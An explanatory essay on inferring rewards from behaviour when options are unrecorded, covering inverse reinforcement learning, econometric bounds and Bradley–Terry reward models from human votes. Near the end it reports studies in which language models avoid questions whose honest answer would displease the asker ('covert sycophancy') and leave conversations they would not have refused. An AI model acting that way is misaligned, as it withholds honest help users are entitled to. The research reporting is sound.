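Suppose a courier always takes job A, which is worth 2 and leads downtown, where the next job is worth 6. The courier never takes job B, and an analyst wants to know whether B could be worth 5. If B leads to the suburbs, where the next job is worth 1, its total is 6, and the courier is right to prefer A, whose total is 8. If B also leads downtown, its total is 11, and the courier should have taken it. The recordings do not show where B leads, so the analyst cannot tell from them whether a value of 5 is compatible with the courier's behaviour.

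Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets of reward functions. The outer set contains those that fit the behaviour for at least one possible destination of each unexplored action, and the inner set contains those that fit for every possible destination. A value of 5 for job B is in the outer set but not the inner one. The set of reward functions that really fit the behaviour lies between the two, and the researchers prove that such data cannot give tighter limits. Economists call the outer set the identified set, because it excludes only what the data rule out.

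They also prove what they call a bitter lesson. If the only data are the demonstrator's own actions, every reward function in the inner set gives the action taken at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. This is because an untaken action might lead to the same next state as the chosen one, and would then have been better if its immediate reward were higher. An analyst who insists on certainty will therefore never conclude that someone accepted a bad job to get a good location.

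Information about the untaken action solves this problem. If other couriers' records show that job B leads to the suburbs, it can be worth at most 7, assuming the courier's choice was not a mistake. The other couriers need not share this courier's values, because the analyst uses their records only to learn where B leads.

Earlier work usually required a reward function to explain what the demonstrator would do in every state, including states they never reached. Lazzati and colleagues require it to explain only behavior in the states the demonstrator visits. But their framework still assumes that the analyst knows every available action, so it would not account for an order on a rival app.

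### Information the expert had

In other cases the record contains every action but omits a reason for choosing it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. Each patient gets the best treatment for them, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An analyst who uses the softmax choice rule infers that B is worth 1.1 units more than A for every patient and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

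The doctors knew the blood pressure, but the analyst does not. In ordinary partial observability, the decision-maker lacks the information too. The same data could come from good doctors whose records omit a measurement or from fallible doctors whose records are complete. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are good, then ask how much information must be missing for that to be true.

Their method has two stages. It first fits a single reward function $\bar r$ to all the recorded episodes, such as all the patients' stays in hospital. It then keeps that function fixed and gives each episode $n$ its own adjustments:

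$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state, and $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a reference point $\mu_k$ and close to 0 when it is far away. Each $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ near $\mu_k$. The method looks for small adjustments that make the recorded actions look close to optimal, and the sum of their absolute values measures how much may be missing. Fixing $\bar r$ first prevents the adjustments from explaining behaviour that the recorded data could have explained.

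The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, a hidden fact determined whether the traveller should turn left or right at a junction. In the two medical tests, the researchers hid some of the recorded variables from the method.

| Data | Actions matched before adjustments | Actions matched after | Average size of adjustments |
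|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one junction | 68% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two junctions, one hidden fact | 60% | 98% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two junctions, two hidden facts | 59% | 97% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak predictor hidden | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two variables hidden | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only time recorded | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
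| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, only time recorded | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only decisions near the junctions. The size of the adjustments depends on how much hidden information affects decisions. Adding a second junction did not increase the adjustments when the same fact governed both turns, but adding a second hidden fact more than doubled them. In the intensive care data, adding variables that predicted treatment poorly hardly changed the adjustments.

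The 5.63 that remains with all the intensive care variables is harder to interpret. It may reflect things doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody recorded. But the method would also make adjustments if some doctors preferred fluids to drugs or made consistent mistakes. We can't use the high match rates to tell these explanations apart, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions it then explains. Benac and colleagues say the measure relies on trusting the doctors and does not recover the missing information itself.

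A missing alternative could produce the same result. If the hospital ran out of a drug on some days, the method would lower that drug's reward for the affected patients, just as it would if an unrecorded symptom had made the drug unsuitable. In the peanut shop, the shopper also had information that the robot lacked, namely whether they had noticed the cheap pack.

### Demonstrators who all miss something

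Most of these methods need demonstrators who choose well among the alternatives they have, but each demonstrator may overlook something different. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice set with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose one shopper always buys the flashy pack of peanuts, and the analyst knows that the shopper loses at most 1 unit of value by doing so. The cheap pack is then worth at most 1 unit more than the flashy one. A second shopper with the same tastes always buys the cheap pack and loses at most 0.2 units, so the flashy pack is worth at most 0.2 units more than the cheap one. Together, these limits put the cheap pack's value minus the flashy pack's between −0.2 and 1, without any assumption about which packs either shopper noticed.

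For behaviour over time, Kim and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each demonstrator's total discounted reward. They keep only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. They fix the overall scale of the rewards, because otherwise making all the rewards tiny would satisfy any limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions, and always shrinks it if the new demonstrator has a tight enough limit and spends enough time on actions that nobody else took.

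The researchers prove that either of two conditions lets the set approach the reward functions that make the best behaviour optimal. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is that every seriously wrong reward function conflicts with the limit of at least one demonstrator, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

The researchers tested the second possibility on a board with 20 portals, each of which moves a traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and planned as if the others did not exist. The researchers then scored the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward function and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. The shortfall averaged 0.39 with one demonstrator and 0.04 with 20, who between them knew every portal. With a standard softmax method, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because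 that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored any given portal.

In a second experiment, they trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five different tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made errors with the rest. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The softmax method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

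These results depend on the limits the researchers supplied. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes very little. The second proof requires some of the limits to be almost exact. But to know that the first shopper loses at most 1 unit by buying the flashy peanuts, an analyst must already have a good idea of how much better the cheap pack could be. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the resulting behaviour performs, but this check requires another way to tell what the demonstrators would count as good performance.

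## Whether the econometric bounds hold for behaviour over time

An analyst who combines several imperfect demonstrators needs to know roughly how far each one falls short, but has no record of the options they considered. Barseghyan and colleagues had the same gap in their data on insurance choices, and they bounded risk aversion while assuming nothing about each household's choice set beyond its minimum size. Their approach looks useful for demonstrators too, although its assumptions are much harder to satisfy for a long series of choices than for a single one.

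### Demonstrations with one step

A one-step demonstration is a discrete choice, so the bounds for hidden choice sets apply to it under the same conditions. Besides the minimum size of the choice set, Barseghyan and colleagues assume that the analyst has a random sample of choices from a population and knows the form of people's values and how tastes vary between people, except for a few parameters. They also assume that tastes are unrelated to recorded circumstances such as prices.

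A robot that learns from one person has no population to observe, but it can use that person's choices on different days instead if the analyst can model how the person's tastes vary from day to day. Softmax shocks are one such model. Suppose a courier sees three jobs every morning and takes job $a$ half the time and jobs $b$ and $c$ a quarter of the time each. The analyst knows that $b$ and $c$ are worth the same and wants to find $v$, the extra value of $a$ over either of them, in units of $\sigma$.

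If the courier always compares all three jobs, $v$ is $\ln(0.5/0.25)$, or 0.69. If the courier compares at least two, job $a$ can be the worst of the three on no more than half the mornings. Under the softmax model, this requires

$$\frac{2}{(1+e^v)(2+e^v)} \le 0.5,$$

so $v$ must be at least −0.58. It has no upper limit, because the courier might like $a$ best every morning but often fail to notice it. The bounds do carry over to a single demonstrator, but here they don't even show whether $a$ is better than the other jobs.

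With only one demonstration, the analyst cannot estimate choice shares. If the courier compared at least two of the three jobs that morning, the analyst can conclude only that the courier did not take the worst one.

### When a demonstration contains an amount

Tobit methods need a recorded amount and a marker for the censored cases, such as the one in *Mind the Gap* (2023), a study of electric vehicle charging. Most demonstrations show what someone did but contain no amount that increases with how much they wanted to do it.

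A payment could supply a censored amount with a known threshold. Suppose the app lets couriers name the bonus they need before they will take a trip, and the lowest bonus they can enter is zero. Couriers who would have gone anyway enter zero, and the others enter the gap between their reservation value and what the trip is worth to them. Tobin's likelihood then applies if the gap is normally distributed and couriers answer honestly, but they have an obvious reason to ask for more than they need.

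Effort is less straightforward to interpret. A person teaching a robot arm might push it harder the more they dislike its movement, and a sensor can measure the force. But people probably don't push at all unless the mistake is bad enough to be worth correcting, and that threshold differs from person to person. This is Nelson's problem with reservation wages, where the threshold is also unknown.

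Hours of work and spending can also serve as amounts. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) analyses people who decide whether to work and how much to consume. Someone who can freely move money between years will spend until an extra dollar is worth as much this year as next, allowing for interest and discounting. Recorded spending therefore shows how the value of money changes over time, which yes-or-no choices alone do not. Someone who can't borrow or save may be unable to adjust their spending this way, just as a worker with fixed hours can't adjust their hours.

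The time people take to decide is an amount too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the difference in reward. If $P$ is the probability of choosing the better option and $T$ is the average decision time, that model implies a difference of

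$$\frac{2P-1}{2T}.$$

When the difference rises from 4 to 6, $P$ rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but the average time falls by 31%. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

Decision times are not Tobit data, because they are not censored at a threshold. If the person also weighed an option the analyst does not know about, the recorded time includes the time spent on that comparison.

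### Whole trajectories as options

One way to extend the bounds to longer demonstrations is to treat each complete trajectory as an option. If four actions are available at each of ten steps, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, trajectories. Even if the analyst assumes that the demonstrator compared at least 1,000 of them, the minimum-size result rules out only the 999 worst as the chosen trajectory. To conclude that the chosen trajectory was in the better half, the analyst would have to assume that the demonstrator compared at least 524,289.

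The bounds also become difficult to compute. In a simulation with softmax shocks, 17 options and a minimum choice set of five, Barseghyan and colleagues had to check 324,513 inequalities, which took a workstation 19 hours. Checking only some of the inequalities still gives valid bounds, but these may be wider, and the bounds for trajectories are already very weak.

Counting trajectories ignores how they are related. Suppose a courier never thinks of one of the four possible first actions but considers every trajectory that begins with one of the other three. The choice set then contains 786,432 trajectories, and the minimum-size result implies that the chosen one is among the best 262,145. An analyst who knew which first action was missing could conclude that the chosen trajectory was at least as good as every other in the set.

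People do seem to ignore whole branches in this way. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to plan between two and eight moves, with two possible moves at each step and a gain or loss for every move. The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, even in versions of the task where a larger gain lay beyond it. A model in which they evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their moves. The best model, which included this kind of pruning and an attraction to places that had usually been rewarding, predicted 91%.

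A courier who plans like this might never consider an unpaid ride across town, and so never think of the well-paid evening on the other side. An analyst who assumes the courier did consider the ride will infer that, to the courier, the evening's work isn't worth it. The minimum-size bounds allow what people consider to depend on their values, as it does here, but Manzini and Mariotti's model does not, because in it people notice each option independently.

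Transport researchers have the same problem with routes. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) explains that researchers cannot list every path through a real road network and do not observe which paths travellers considered. A common solution is to generate some plausible paths and give all the others a probability of zero. Since the costs used to generate the paths usually differ from the costs being estimated, the estimates can stay wrong however much data there is.

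*Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) builds its list of alternatives mainly from routes that riders took, merging those that overlap by at least 80%. It adds the shortest path because a list of observed routes alone may be incomplete and biased towards routes that people liked. But for many trips, the shortest path may be the only route on the list that no rider took. Freedman and colleagues found, with routes across lava, that a wrong list can reverse the preference an analyst infers.

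Recursive models predict one turn at a time, so they don't need a list of possible paths. Multiplying the turn probabilities gives a softmax rule over every feasible path, including the infinitely many paths with loops discussed in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020). Zimmermann and Frejinger show that the best-known recursive model is equivalent to Ziebart's method for inverse reinforcement learning. The model makes the computation manageable by assuming that travellers can choose any path in the network, so it does not help if they overlooked some.

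### One step at a time

An analyst could instead apply the minimum-size bounds separately at each step. In the dynamic softmax model that Rawat and Rust describe, each step is a choice between actions based on their long-run values $Q$, so the bounds limit the differences in $Q$ if the courier compares at least two actions in each state.

Even the assumption that people consider at least two options may be too strong. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* calculates how someone with limited capacity should explore a large tree of possible actions, and finds that sampling just one or two actions per level is almost always best. If people sometimes consider only one, the bounds require a limit on how often this happens.

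Getting from $Q$ to the reward adds another difficulty, because the analyst has to subtract the discounted value of the next state. That value depends on what the courier can do there, so an option missing from a later step distorts the reward inferred for an earlier one. We can use the softmax equations in Kang to calculate the size of this error in a small example.

### A missing final step

Suppose a courier chooses between job A, which ends downtown, and job B, which ends in the suburbs. Afterwards the courier can take a last job, go home or leave for a rival app. The company knows where each job ends and the rewards in both places for taking the last job and for going home, but it does not know about the rival app. The discount factor is $\beta$, and $\sigma$ is 1.

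Let $W_j$ be the value of the place where job $j$ ends, calculated from the recorded actions alone. If leaving has a reward of $x_j$, the true value is

$$V_j = \ln\left(e^{W_j} + e^{x_j}\right).$$

The probability $q_j$ of leaving is $e^{x_j - V_j}$, so the probability of taking a recorded action is $1-q_j = e^{W_j - V_j}$. Rearranging gives

$$V_j = W_j + g_j, \qquad g_j = -\ln(1-q_j).$$

The rival app therefore adds $g_j$ to the value of being in that place. If half the couriers leave, for example, it adds 0.69.

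Suppose the company records every choice between A and B but has no record of the couriers leaving. The log odds of choosing A are

$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} = r_A - r_B + \beta(V_A - V_B).$$

The company subtracts $\beta(W_A - W_B)$, because it thinks the recorded actions are the only ones. Its estimate of the difference in reward is therefore

$$r_A - r_B + \beta(g_A - g_B).$$

With exit probabilities of 0.5 downtown and 0.1 in the suburbs, and a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate is too high by $0.9 \times (0.693 - 0.105)$, or 0.53. If the two jobs are worth the same to the courier, the company will conclude that A is better. The courier chooses A partly to be near the rival's customers, but the company attributes the choice to the job itself.

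Suppose the company learns that couriers can leave, but knows only that they do so at most half the time in either place. Each $g_j$ is then between 0 and 0.693, so the true difference is within $0.9 \times 0.693$, or 0.62, of the estimate. These limits are sharp, since each exit probability in that range can be produced by some reward for leaving. They would also hold if the courier could leave before taking either job, because this would not change the odds of choosing A over B.

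The company might notice that some trips have no second action. If leaving were the only cause, it could count these gaps and remove the error. But a gap can also occur because a phone loses its signal, so the share of trips with a gap is only an upper limit on the exit probability. If 50% of trips downtown and 10% of those in the suburbs have gaps, the estimate of 0.53 implies a true difference between −0.09 and 0.62.

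Methods for filling in hidden steps would not help, because they use only the moves in the analyst's model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient method for cases such as car journeys with intermittent GPS signals. If the company's model left out the rival app, this method would treat every courier who left as having taken a last job or gone home.

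### Missing whole trips

Suppose instead that the company keeps only trips that end in a recorded action, so that when a courier leaves, the earlier choice between A and B disappears as well. The recorded log odds are

$$\ln\frac{P_A(1-q_A)}{P_B(1-q_B)} = \ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} - (g_A - g_B).$$

After the company subtracts $\beta(W_A - W_B)$ as before, its estimate is

$$r_A - r_B - (1-\beta)(g_A - g_B).$$

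The error is now $-0.1 \times 0.588$, or about −0.06. If the exit probabilities are at most 0.5, the true difference is within 0.07 of the estimate. Discarding more data has therefore improved the estimate, since the corresponding bound is 0.62 when only the final step is missing.

Suppose the two jobs are worth the same, and that without the rival app, being downtown would be worth 1.61 and being in the suburbs 0.69. Out of 1,000 trips, the courier would choose A about 795 times and B 205 times. The company underestimates how attractive downtown is, so job A itself looks too good. But the company loses half of the A trips and only a tenth of the B trips, which leaves about 397 and 185. This makes job A look less popular than it is and offsets most of the first error.

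How closely the two effects cancel depends on the discount factor. The table uses the same exit probabilities.

| Discount factor | Error if only the final step is missing | Error if whole trips are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.59 |

The cancellation is exact without discounting because of the softmax rule over whole paths that Zimmermann and Frejinger describe. The probability of choosing job $j$ and then recorded action $a$ is proportional to

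$$\exp\bigl(r_j + r(j,a) - (1-\beta)V_j\bigr).$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the last term disappears and the odds between two recorded trips depend only on the rewards along those trips, so deleting all the other trips leaves the odds unchanged. When $\beta$ is below 1, the formula still contains $V_j$, which includes the value of the option to leave.

### When the errors do not cancel

The company benefits from the cancellation only if the log omits all the trips that end with the courier leaving. If the log keeps half of them, with the final step missing, the error is 0.29. The cancellation also depends on the courier expecting the chance to leave. If the rival's order comes as a surprise after the first job, it cannot have affected the choice between A and B. Omitting the final step then causes no error, but omitting whole trips causes an error of −0.59.

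Uncertainty about where a job ends can also prevent the errors from cancelling. Suppose there is no discounting and job A is equally likely to end in a place where 90% of couriers leave or in one where none do, while nobody leaves after job B. On average, the option to leave adds 1.15 to the value of choosing A. But only 45% of the A trips are missing from the log, which reduces the log odds by 0.60. The estimate is therefore 0.55 too high, even if the company knows how likely each destination is.

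A longer delay makes discounting matter more. If the chance to leave comes $k$ steps after the choice between A and B, and the courier has only one possible action at each step in between, the errors are

$$\beta^k(g_A-g_B) \quad\text{and}\quad -(1-\beta^k)(g_A-g_B)$$

for a missing final step and for missing whole trips respectively. With $k = 10$ and a discount factor of 0.9, they are 0.20 and −0.38, so losing the whole trips now does more harm than losing only the final step.

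The shocks must also be independent, and as large in the second period as in the first. If the second-period shocks are half as large, the option to leave adds only half of $g_j$ to the value of each place, and missing whole trips cause an error of −0.32. The cancellation can also fail if couriers have different tastes, because those who leave may value the jobs differently from those who stay. Another exception is the model in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, where a path becomes less attractive if it passes through points with many options. The company would then have to know about the rival app to count the options correctly.

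Both calculations assume that the company knows the discount factor, which is often hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) studies how farmers in Story County, Iowa, choose their crops. Assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability, it places the discount factor for one group between 0.681 and 0.848. For the courier, that range would imply an error between −0.19 and −0.09 when whole trips are missing. The range for the discount factor is fragile, though, since changing how the study smooths its estimates moves it to between 0.459 and 0.629.

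The company must also know the second-period rewards for the recorded actions. Without them, even a complete record of when couriers leave would not be enough. Economists who study firms entering and leaving a market face this problem. They can often see when a firm closes, but not its scrap value, which is what the owners get for closing it. Aguirregabiria and colleagues describe a result by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki that economists cannot use firms' behaviour to separate the scrap value from the entry cost and the fixed operating cost.

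Suppose a firm pays to enter one year, starts operating the next, and has an annual discount factor of 0.9. Raising the scrap value by $100,000 and the entry cost by $90,000, while lowering the fixed cost by $10,000 a year, would not change the firm's behaviour. This is an example of potential shaping. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that assuming the scrap value, entry cost and fixed cost are all positive gives tighter lower bounds on the entry cost and scrap value.

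To get a single answer, researchers have to fix the scrap value, the fixed cost or the entry cost. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) reports that they usually fix one of the first two. In its example, the predicted response to a change in conditions hardly depends on the assumed scrap value but depends heavily on the assumed fixed cost. This is probably partly because a $10,000 mistake in the annual fixed cost has to be offset by changes of $100,000 in the scrap value and $90,000 in the entry cost.

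## Human comparisons and AI choices when refusal is not recorded

Economists can usually see when a firm leaves a market, even if they can't see what leaving was worth to its owners. People who compare AI responses often can't reject both. They read two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, so the record shows a winner even when both responses were useless. A developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores responses, and then trains an AI system to produce responses with high scores.

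### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]}}.$$

This is the softmax choice rule with two options and $\sigma$ set to 1. If one response wins 73% of the votes, its score is 1 higher than the other's. As with the tuna sales, the data determine this difference but not the level of the scores. The level can differ from prompt to prompt, because nobody compares responses to different prompts.

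Suppose someone asks two AI systems about the dose of a medicine but could ask a pharmacist instead. A response must be worth at least zero for the person to rely on it. If the two responses are worth 3 and 2, both are good enough. If they are worth −2 and −3, the person should ask the pharmacist. The first response wins 73% of the votes in both cases. A reward model still gives each response a number, but the votes don't determine whether that number is above the person's threshold.

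### When voters can reject both responses

Some protocols record rejection. The annotator instructions in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) allow a vote for either response or for "Both Fail". Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous models, has had a "both are bad" button since April 2023, alongside a button for ties.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. They assume that a voter rejects both responses if neither reaches a threshold, or reservation value, and otherwise picks the better one. If the two responses and the threshold have independent Gumbel shocks with the same scale, the vote becomes a softmax choice among three options.

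Suppose that 50% of voters choose response A, 30% choose B and 20% reject both. A is then worth $\ln(50/20)$, or 0.92, more than the threshold, and B is worth 0.41 more. If the share rejecting both rises to 30%, and A still gets five votes for every three that B gets, A is worth 0.38 more than the threshold and B is worth 0.13 less. The difference between A and B is 0.51 in both cases.

The Arena votes changed in much this way. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that people compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, although the data identify voters only by network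 address.

A developer who set the score of a barely acceptable response to zero in 2023 would therefore have had to move the zero in 2024. Chen and colleagues show that votes on other unchanged models can provide most of the correction, reducing the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. We can't tell from the votes whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws, since either would make them reject more responses.

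Ties are weaker evidence about values than one might expect. Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions 1–3% more accurate, even though ties were still among the outcomes to predict. Ties were 37% more likely than usual on very easy questions, where both models probably succeeded, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings.

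Developers can also replace human voters with an AI judge, which may rarely decline to pick a winner. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie, a category that included cases where both responses were poor. Such a judge's choices would give little evidence about which responses were acceptable.

### Close values and hidden differences

Even when people vote for one response, the size of the majority may not show how much better it is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds of a vote as

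$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the voter would find after considering everything relevant, and $\beta$ measures how well the voter notices it. The default $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of choosing the first response.

Suppose people compare two computer programs that differ in value by only 0.2, and they pay full attention, so $\beta$ is 1. The better program wins 55% of the votes. In another comparison, one program has a security flaw that makes it worth 4 less than the other, but hardly anyone notices, so $\beta$ is 0.05. The safe program also wins 55% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a difference of 0.2, and collecting more votes would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

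Low attention also means that more votes are needed to learn which response is better. Xing derives a lower bound which implies that an analyst would need more than 80 votes on either pair to identify the better program with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving $\beta$ would roughly quadruple that number.

If defaults can take any value, the votes don't even determine which response is better. The 55% vote share could come from a program that is worth 1 less but has a default of 1.2 in its favour. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of values can fit any set of vote probabilities. Without defaults, every majority favours the better response, so the votes determine which response in each pair is better, but not by how much. Developers can randomise which response appears first, but that does not remove a default in favour of long or confident responses.

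### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Xing gives an example in which there are no defaults and the majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model still gets the ranking wrong. Responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Voters easily see that B is better than C, but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either. The table uses a version in which voters compare each pair equally often.

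| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Votes for the better response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. When every pair gets the same number of votes, fitting the model means matching each response's total wins. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128 times. B gets 88 of its wins against C, where its advantage is obvious.

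No set of scores could have matched these votes exactly. If one did, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C, but here the first two add up to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Xing shows that scores can match a set of votes exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle like the one from A to B to C and back to A. Uniformly low attention doesn't violate this condition, because it shrinks every difference by the same factor.

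The ranking also depends on how often people compared each pair. If they compared A with B one and a half times as often as the other pairs, the same method would rank A first, even though nobody's values or attention had changed. An analyst who followed the majority in each pair would have got the order right in both cases.

### The evidence from Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for such cycles in 57,477 Arena votes. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. He found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds could not come from scores. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

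These votes therefore don't fit any single set of scores exactly, but the misfit is small. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the result, so that chance would produce it 6% of the time. The votes also combine different prompts and different people. If voters rank the models differently, their combined votes can form a cycle even if every voter is perfectly attentive. Xing acknowledges this, and does not show that the Arena's actual rankings are wrong.

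His evidence that attention varies comes from a separate experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer. The same difference in angle affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. The odds of choosing a bar rose about as much with an extra second spent looking at it as with a full step of improvement in its angle. But leaning towards a bar may make people look at it longer, as well as the reverse, and judging angles is much simpler than judging essays or code.

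### What a good fit shows

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a similar result for votes that no scores can match. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then finds the closest probabilities that any scores could produce, giving more weight to the pairs that people compare more often. In one of the paper's simulations, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When scores could match the votes, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

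They also describe a kind of data that the model always fits. If the winning response to each prompt is drawn from one source and the losing response independently from another, a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is in the first source than in the second. Suppose a developer labels a large model's responses as winners and a small model's as losers, without asking anyone to compare them. A response that makes up 6% of the large model's output and 2% of the small model's gets a score of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The scores fit the labels perfectly, but they measure how much more typical a response is of the large model than of the small one.

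Pukdee and colleagues want a reward model to learn the vote probabilities, so they count a good fit as success. Xing wants to know what people would prefer if they considered the responses properly, which a model that fits the votes well may not capture. If voters have a default of 1.5 in favour of a brief response that is worth 1 less than the other, they choose it 62% of the time. If the same taste for brevity affects all their votes, the scores can match the votes perfectly but count that taste as part of the responses' value.

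### AI systems that have to choose

Researchers have also begun to study choices made by AI systems. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks. Each model had to name A or B on the first line of its response and then start on the task it had chosen.

| What the model chose between | Material | Choices per model |
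|---|---|---|
| A shorter and a longer version of the same task | Three tedious kinds of task, such as sorting words, and three creative ones, such as writing metaphors | 900 |
| Two questions to answer | 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 synthetic ones | 900 |
| Two professional tasks to work on | 180 tasks from nine industries | 720 |

The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Nearly all of them favoured the synthetic questions, which the researchers call "leisure" questions, over the other kinds. A language model wrote these by working backwards from essays that models produced when told to write about anything they wanted. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that a model would choose the most popular kind 97% of the time. In professional work, technical services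 ranked first and real estate last.

The models also tended to pass over questions whose honest answer would upset the asker. Wang and colleagues estimate an effect of −310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy and suggest that the model avoids saying anything when the truth is unflattering. But the models had to answer one of the two questions, and might have been willing to answer both.

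Real estate's negative score has the same limitation, because it compares real estate with the other industries in the test. Adding much less popular tasks would raise it. A model that would have accepted every task, given the option to refuse, could make the same choices as one that would have refused them all.

### When models can answer "equal" or "depends"

*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper by Pranav Mahajan and colleagues, tests what happens when a language model does not have to choose between two options. It is unrelated to the vehicle-charging study of the same title. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and creativity, should take priority. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which two actions supported different values. In some versions, a model could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended on the situation.

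When asked directly about values, the models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models almost never chose an action. The researchers then left out the neutral answers, used the rest to rank 16 values, and compared each model's stated ranking with the ranking revealed by its choices.

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Agreement between the two rankings | Correlation of agreement with model capability |
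|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models | −0.20 |
| Only in direct questions about values | Higher, for example up from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The other two rows support neither of the conclusions a reader would draw from the middle row alone: that models mostly act on the values they state, and that more capable models do so more consistently.

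Leaving out neutral answers is also a form of selection. If a model answers "it depends" to nine of ten questions that ask it to choose between privacy and creativity, and picks privacy once, privacy has won every comparison that is counted. The higher agreement in the middle row may mean that models act consistently on their strong preferences, as the researchers suggest, but it doesn't show that those preferences cover most of the situations a model will face.

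Answering "it depends" is also different from refusing. A model may give that answer because it needs more information, even if it would willingly take either action. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Fish and Sleight, 2025) came closer to offering an outside option by giving models a way to end a conversation. Many models used it, in many cases leaving conversations where they would not otherwise have refused the request. A model's willingness to comply was therefore a poor guide to whether it would have stayed.

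### Reading the probabilities directly

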